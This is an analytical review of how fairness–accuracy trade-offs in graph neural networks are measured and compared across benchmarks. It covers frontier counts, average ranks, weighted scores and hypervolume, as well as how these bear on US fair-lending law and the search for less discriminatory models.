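Sasaki's 2025 benchmark lets readers compare the trade-off across many datasets. It combines eight methods, four GNNs and three stopping rules, for up to 96 configurations per graph. The methods are the unmodified GNN, FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN, FairDrop, undersampling of the training data, FairGB (which rebalances the groups) and BIND (which removes training nodes that contribute to bias). Some configurations ran out of memory or time, so most graphs have fewer than 96 results.

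The nine graphs are Credit, Bail, four versions of Pokec, and three from the knowledge graphs DBpedia, YAGO and Wikidata. The table gives the correlation between AUC-ROC and each gap across configurations. A positive number means more accurate configurations tend to have larger gaps.

| Graph | Kind | AUC-ROC and ΔSP | AUC-ROC and ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | semi-synthetic | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Bail | semi-synthetic | 0.05 | −0.54 |
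| Pokec-n | social | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Pokec-z | social | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Pokec-n-Large | social | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Pokec-z-Large | social | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| DBpedia | knowledge | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| YAGO | knowledge | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Wikidata | knowledge | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Sasaki concludes that knowledge graphs have clearer trade-offs than the other kinds of graph. The correlations support this on average, although Credit's correlation is close to those of DBpedia and YAGO.

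The AUC-ROC and F1 labels in the results tables appear to be swapped. On Credit, the row labelled AUC has values of about 87.5, which is the F1 of predicting "no default" for everyone. Most other studies report an AUC-ROC of about 70 on that graph.

The labels in the separate table of correlations seem correct. Across the seven methods with results for a GCN on Credit, the correlation with ΔSP is 0.80 for the row labelled F1 and −0.02 for the row labelled AUC. The correlation table gives 0.62 for AUC-ROC and −0.08 for F1, which fits the results only if their F1 and AUC rows are swapped. The DBpedia results also suggest that the rows are swapped.

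With the rows corrected, the unmodified GCN has an AUC-ROC of only 54.3 on DBpedia and 59.6 on Wikidata. Some of the trade-off on these graphs may therefore reflect the difference between models that learned very little and models that learned more. FairSIN and undersampling are both supposed to reduce ΔSP, but on Wikidata ΔSP rose from 2.0 to 21.1 points with FairSIN, while AUC-ROC rose from 59.6 to 69.1. Undersampling had almost the same effect.

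### Which methods reach the frontier

Sasaki also counted how many non-dominated results each method had on five metrics: accuracy, AUC-ROC, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO. The table shows the total counts for each kind of graph.

| Method | Semi-synthetic (2 graphs) | Social (4) | Knowledge (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GNN | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| FairGNN | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| NIFTY | 0 | 21 | 10 |
| FairSIN | 5 | 23 | 18 |
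| FairDrop | 3 | 7 | 36 |
| Undersampling | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| FairGB | 5 | 7 (2 graphs) | – |
| BIND | – | 0 (2 graphs) | – |

FairDrop has by far the most frontier results on knowledge graphs but among the fewest on social graphs. NIFTY has 21 on social graphs and none on Credit or Bail. The unmodified GNN has eight on Pokec-n-Large but none on the two smaller Pokec graphs, where at least one other configuration is as good or better on every metric.

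These counts are a rough guide at best. Being non-dominated is easy with five metrics, three of which measure similar aspects of accuracy. FairDrop's counts of 17 on DBpedia and 13 on Wikidata also exceed the 12 combinations of GNN and stopping rule, so Sasaki must have counted more than these combinations, perhaps several settings for each.

### Why a correlation is not the slope of a frontier

A correlation describes all the configurations, including the dominated ones, while a frontier contains only the best. The two can show opposite trends, as in these invented results, where each pair gives AUC-ROC and then ΔSP.

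| Results | Correlation | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 12), (62, 10), (64, 8), (70, 2), (72, 4), (74, 6) | −0.83 | (70, 2), (72, 4), (74, 6) |
| (60, 4), (62, 8), (64, 12), (66, 16), (67, 3) | +0.28 | (67, 3) |

In the first row, three poor models are worse on both axes than the other three, which makes the correlation between AUC-ROC and ΔSP strongly negative. But among the good models, each extra point of AUC-ROC still comes with one more point of ΔSP. In the second row, accuracy and unfairness tend to rise together, but one model dominates all the others, so there is no trade-off to make.

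A correlation also has no units, so doubling every ΔSP value would leave it unchanged, even though each additional point of AUC-ROC would then come with twice as much additional ΔSP. Wikidata's correlation is 0.87 and YAGO's is 0.68, which shows that Wikidata's results lie closer to a line but does not show that its trade-off is steeper.

A correlation across configurations does not predict the effect of increasing one method's strength. Sasaki's results combine different GNNs, methods and stopping rules, and changing the stopping rule often moves a point vertically. Suppose a stronger penalty always lowers both AUC-ROC and ΔSP, but one GNN has higher AUC-ROC and lower ΔSP than another at every strength. Each GNN then has a trade-off, but the correlation between AUC-ROC and ΔSP across both GNNs could be zero or negative.

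On the Bail dataset, configurations with a higher AUC-ROC tended to have a smaller ΔEO, with a correlation of −0.54. But ten results were non-dominated on the five metrics, so choosing among them still meant trading one metric against another.

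## Comparing methods and choosing a point on the frontier

A frontier excludes dominated models but does not rank the rest. Researchers who want a single winner therefore reduce the results to a score, and the winner can differ between two reasonable scores. In a large benchmark of fair graph methods, Fairwalk ties for first by number of frontiers reached but is near the bottom by average rank.

### A benchmark of ten methods

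Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, ran ten methods on seven graphs. The study appeared at the KDD conference in 2025. Seven of the methods aim at fairness between groups. Four of these are FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and Fairwalk, and the other three are:

- CrossWalk, which steers random walks across the boundaries between groups.
- FairEdit, which changes the graph's edges.
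- FairVGNN, which masks features that correlate with the sensitive attribute.

InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE are designed instead for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. The unmodified baselines are a GCN and DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and ignores node features.

The graphs are Pokec-z, Pokec-n, German, Credit, Bail and two new co-authorship networks, AMiner-S (39,424 researchers) and AMiner-L (129,726 researchers). On the new graphs, the model predicts a researcher's main field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. Dong, Wang and colleagues tuned every method by grid search, kept the settings with the lowest validation loss and averaged three runs. Each method therefore has one point per graph, chosen without regard to fairness.

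The table summarises their AUC-ROC and ΔSP results in two ways, both calculated from the published averages. The second column counts the graphs on which each method is on the frontier, out of those it could process. The ranks cover only German, Credit and Bail, the three graphs on which no method ran out of memory.

| Model | Frontiers reached | Average rank, AUC-ROC | Average rank, ΔSP | Sum of ranks |
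|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVGNN | 4 of 5 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| EDITS | 2 of 3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| FairEdit | 1 of 3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| NIFTY | 3 of 7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| FairGNN | 3 of 6 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| DeepWalk | 1 of 7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Fairwalk | 4 of 7 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| CrossWalk | 3 of 7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Unmodified GCN | 1 of 7 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

### What counts and ranks reward

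Counting how often a method is on the frontier favours methods that are extreme on one axis, and it treats a near miss like a complete failure. On Pokec-n, Fairwalk misses the frontier because CrossWalk's ΔSP is 0.08 points smaller and its AUC-ROC is slightly higher. Counting also favours anyone who enters many versions of a method, and Sasaki's Pareto counts have the same weakness.

Average rank favors methods that rarely do badly, but it ignores how large the differences are. On the German graph, EDITS and NIFTY are one rank apart with gaps of 0.18 and 0.26 points, while FairGNN and the GCN are also one rank apart with gaps of 14.2 and 32.4 points.

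A method's rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. On Pokec-z, FairGNN and Fairwalk tie for the best sum of ranks. FairGNN wins if we leave out CrossWalk, and Fairwalk wins if we leave out DeepWalk, even though both omitted models are dominated and nobody would choose them.

### The benchmark's advice

Like Merchant and Castillo, Dong, Wang and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere, so their practical guide depends on the user's priorities:

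| Priority | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Small ΔSP and ΔEO, with accuracy and speed less important | Fairwalk, CrossWalk |
| A balance between accuracy and group fairness | FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit, NIFTY |
| Small ΔSP and ΔEO, and similar accuracy in each group | FairGNN |
| Individual fairness in general | GUIDE |

The four methods in the second row are also the top four by sum of ranks. Those ranks come from three graphs whose edges researchers computed from the features, so they are weak evidence about real social networks. EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on the other four graphs.

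The advice to use Fairwalk or CrossWalk also needs care. On German and Credit, their AUC-ROCs are between 51% and 56%, so their small gaps partly reflect nearly random scores. On Pokec-z, Fairwalk dominates the GCN, but that GCN is a weak baseline, which makes it easier to conclude that improving fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. Its AUC-ROC is only 64.2%, compared with 70.1% in Merchant and Castillo's benchmark and 74.9% in Qian and colleagues'.

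Some of the smallest gaps may also be misleading. Fairwalk's ΔSP on Pokec-z is 0.60 points with a reported standard deviation of 1.89, but three non-negative numbers averaging 0.60 cannot have a standard deviation above 1.04. The figures would make sense if the benchmark averaged signed differences before taking the absolute value, but then large gaps in opposite directions could cancel.

Each of the three individual-fairness methods did best on the metric it was designed for, but their effects on group gaps varied. On Pokec-n, InFoRM reduced ΔSP from 14.3 to 6.6 points, while REDRESS increased it to 23.8.

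### Weighted scores

A weighted score makes the trade-off explicit:

score = AUC-ROC − k × gap

Here k is the number of points of AUC-ROC that a user would give up to shrink the gap by one point. Suppose model A has an AUC-ROC of 0.72 and a gap of 3 points, and model B has an AUC-ROC of 0.69 and a gap of 1 point. Neither dominates the other. A is the better choice if k is below 1.5, and B is better if k is above 1.5.

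Some scores have an exchange rate that is harder to see. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the distance to the ideal point:

DTI = √[ (1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP² ]

A smaller distance is better. At 70% accuracy and a ΔSP of 6 points, cutting ΔSP by one point reduces the distance about as much as gaining 0.2 points of accuracy. At the same accuracy and a ΔSP of 30 points, it reduces the distance as much as gaining a full point. The formula gives very little weight to small gaps. With AUC-ROC in place of accuracy, A is at a distance of 0.28 and B at 0.31, so A ranks higher.

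### Hypervolume

For a single model, hypervolume is the area of the rectangle between its point and a reference point that is worse on both axes:

hypervolume = (AUC-ROC − reference AUC-ROC) × (reference gap − gap)

The reference point can decide the winner:

| Reference AUC-ROC | Reference gap | Model A (0.72, 3) | Model B (0.69, 1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5 | 0.07 × 2 = 0.14 | 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 | B |
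| 0.65 | 10 | 0.07 × 7 = 0.49 | 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 | A |
| 0.67 | 5 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 | 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 | A |

With a reference AUC-ROC of 0.65, which model wins changes when the reference gap is about 5.7 points. A larger reference gap makes both models look fair, so the difference in AUC-ROC matters more.

The hypervolume of several models is the total area they cover, with overlaps counted once, so dominated models add nothing. At the first reference point, A and B together cover 0.14 + 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.22. A method therefore scores higher for offering a range of trade-offs as well as for getting close to the ideal corner.

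If every point on frontier A is dominated by a point on frontier B, B has the larger hypervolume. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives this property as a reason for using hypervolume. However, B can also have the larger hypervolume without dominating every point on A.

That study measures both losses from 0 to 1 and puts the reference point at (1, 1), where the predictive score is 0 and the gap is 100 points. With AUC-ROC as the predictive score, A gets 0.72 × 0.97 = 0.698 and B gets 0.69 × 0.99 = 0.683. A fixed point like this makes results comparable across studies, but random predictions with no gap already get 0.5.

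*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) describes a reference point at the worst result for each objective, then adopts one more favourable to fairness, on the grounds that the fairness loss is harder to reduce. The paper's own method scored best. Shifting the point is a legitimate way to express a priority, but readers need to know whether the researchers chose the new point before seeing the results.

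### FairGDiff's scores

*Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses hypervolume to evaluate FairGDiff, a diffusion model that generates synthetic graphs for training other models. Diffusion models learn to create data by removing noise. For each pair of nodes from the same group, FairGDiff looks for a similar pair from different groups, and vice versa. It uses these matches to estimate how the edges would change if group membership were different, and trains on both the original and the estimated graph.

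On the NBA data, a GCN trained on the original graph had an accuracy of 72.1%, a ΔSP of 7.2 points and a ΔEO of 10.6. Training on FairGDiff's graph gave 68.1%, 1.8 and 4.8. Wang, Du and colleagues combine the three measures by multiplying their distances from a reference point:

H = |accuracy − reference| × |ΔSP − reference| × |ΔEO − reference|

The reference for each metric is its worst value among the compared methods. FairGDiff has the highest published score on all three graphs in the main comparison and in two of five further comparisons that use contrastive learning, a way of learning representations without labels.

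Under this rule, a method that is worst on any one metric scores zero. On the NBA data, FairWire has the lowest average accuracy and one version of FairDrop has the largest average ΔEO, so both should score zero. Their published scores are 2.32 and 2.66, which do not follow from applying the rule to the published averages.

Applying the rule to those averages still puts FairGDiff first on NBA and Pokec-n. On Pokec-z, however, an earlier generator called FairGen ranks first, by 397 to 332. A difference in the metrics' units cannot explain the reversal, because it would multiply every method's score by the same factor.

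A reference point based on the worst competitor has the same weakness as average rank. Suppose the largest gap in a comparison is 5 points and B beats A, as in the first row of the hypervolume table. Adding a third model with a gap of 10 points and an AUC-ROC of at least 0.65 would put A ahead, although neither A nor B has changed.

### Privacy as a third objective

Privacy may matter as well as accuracy and fairness. In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) also measured what an attacker could learn from a GNN's node representations. They trained one model to guess a private attribute from the representations (age on the NBA graph, gender on the two Pokec graphs), and others to guess whether a node had been in the training data.

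They tested five kinds of intervention on a GCN, GraphSAGE and a GAT:

- Adversarial debiasing is the approach behind FairGNN.
- Embedding projection penalises overlap between the representations and sensitive information.
- Edge weighting adapts Fairwalk's idea to message passing by giving more weight to under-represented groups.
- Filtering adds penalties for breaking fairness constraints, which can cover several sensitive attributes at once.
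- Fair learning trains an adversary to guess the sensitive attribute from the predictions.

More accurate models tended to leak more private information. Filtering and projection reduced the leakage but substantially lowered accuracy. Adversarial debiasing reduced the fairness gaps with little overall effect on privacy, so making a model fairer does not necessarily make it more private.

Combining methods sometimes helped. For the GCN on NBA, edge weighting with adversarial debiasing gave the best fairness results and the least leakage. But the test set contains only a quarter of the roughly 310 labelled players, so small differences between methods on that graph mean little. On the Pokec graphs, all the combined methods had gaps near zero.

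If privacy is a third axis, a model that looks dominated on a plot of accuracy against ΔSP could still be worth choosing because it leaks less private information. A single score would then need a weight for privacy as well as one for fairness.

### Three ways to choose one model

Someone who has to deploy a model needs one point, not a ranking of methods. The Pokec-z results from Dong, Wang and colleagues make a convenient example:

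| Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairVGNN | 71.19 | 6.33 | none |
| FairGNN | 69.47 | 2.06 | none |
| DeepWalk | 66.50 | 5.49 | FairGNN |
| Fairwalk | 64.92 | 0.60 | none |
| Unmodified GCN | 64.16 | 10.4 | four models |
| NIFTY | 62.58 | 2.48 | FairGNN, Fairwalk |
| CrossWalk | 58.99 | 1.75 | Fairwalk |

One rule takes the most accurate model under a gap limit, and another takes the fairest model above an accuracy floor:

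| Choice | Gap limit that leads to it | AUC-ROC floor that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| FairVGNN | 7 points | 70% |
| FairGNN | 5 points | 65% |
| Fairwalk | 2 points | 60% |

The third rule uses a stated limit on how much AUC-ROC the user will give up for each point of ΔSP removed. Moving from FairVGNN to FairGNN lowers AUC-ROC by 0.40 points per point of ΔSP removed, and moving from FairGNN to Fairwalk lowers it by 3.1. A user willing to give up one point of AUC-ROC per point of ΔSP would therefore choose FairGNN.

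Limits and floors are easy to explain, but a tiny difference can change which method qualifies. FairGNN exceeds a limit of 2 points by 0.06, far less than its reported spread of 1.82. Replacing it with Fairwalk would lower AUC-ROC by 4.6 points.

A minimum AUC-ROC set as a percentage also needs a stated baseline. Requiring at least 98% of the unmodified GCN's AUC-ROC would select Fairwalk, while requiring at least 98% of the best tested AUC-ROC would select FairVGNN.

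*FairProp* applies the first kind of floor to link prediction. Among methods that keep at least 98% of the unmodified model's AUC, FairProp has the smallest parity gap on all three citation networks. Repeating the exercise with other floors gives different winners:

| Floor | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | EDITS | EDITS | EDITS |
| 98% | FairProp | FairProp | FairProp |
| 95% | FairProp | FairGP | FairWire |

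FairProp keeps between 98.4% and 98.9% of the original AUC, so it narrowly meets the 98% floor but would miss a floor of 99%.

### Who should set the limit

The choice of rule affects who bears the uncertainty, because a gap limit leaves the lender with whatever accuracy remains, while an accuracy floor leaves applicants with whatever gap remains. There is therefore a good case for a regulator to set the gap limit, after hearing from the people affected, and for the lender to document how much accuracy its business needs.

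AUC-ROC is a poor way to express that need, because a lender's losses depend on the loans it makes at its threshold. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports the argument that judging alternatives requires considering utility, risk tolerance and business constraints. A lender could state its requirement in terms of expected losses, and a regulator could then check whether a fairer model meets it.

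Researchers can show how much AUC-ROC methods lose under different limits on discrimination, but they should choose a limit before seeing which method it favours.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

In US law, a less discriminatory alternative can defeat a lender's claim that its business needs the disputed model. Laufer and colleagues explain that these cases fall under disparate impact, a doctrine covering neutral-looking policies that harm one group more. Such claims can arise in employment, housing and lending, but federal enforcement has weakened. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has joined other agencies in ending enforcement of these claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts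 community development association sued over the changes in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports at least two lawsuits. California's legislators, by contrast, passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026).

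### Should the frontier decide?

Many models can be equally accurate but treat groups differently, and this is the best argument for giving the frontier legal weight. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a discriminatory algorithm nearly always has a less discriminatory alternative, and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find one.

Later experiments in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) support this. The highest and lowest disparate impact among trained models often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5%. The largest exception was random forests on mortgage data, where choosing the model with the least disparate impact could lower accuracy by about 5%. Under the paper's stopping rule, a firm can end its search once an upper bound on the benefit of continuing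 falls below a set level.

A search can also cover different types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recommends comparing model families as a low-effort first step before tuning within one family. For graphs, the search would include an MLP and several GNNs, as well as different settings of one GNN.

The main objection to relying on the frontier alone is that people can game the measurements. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that approves exactly the good borrowers in a lender's old data and every applicant in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that courts also need a standard of reasonableness, which would consider whether an alternative is much more complex than the original and whether it is likely to work on future applicants.

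Missing labels make the comparison harder. Repayment can take years to observe, and a court cannot directly check whether a proposed alternative would have been right about the applicants the lender refused.

Statistical tests can help when data are limited, but the starting assumption affects how to interpret the result. The test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* assumes that no alternative exists unless the data show otherwise. With a small sample, it may miss a real alternative, so a lender can't take a negative result as proof that none exists. The test also requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, which is stricter than dominance on overall AUC-ROC.

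Even perfect measurements would not fully settle which model to choose. If the Pokec-z models were credit models, a lender using the GCN would have trouble defending it, because FairGNN is more accurate and has a much smaller gap. A lender using FairVGNN could reply that FairGNN's AUC-ROC is 1.7 points lower. The frontier doesn't show whether that difference matters to the business, so a court would have to decide.
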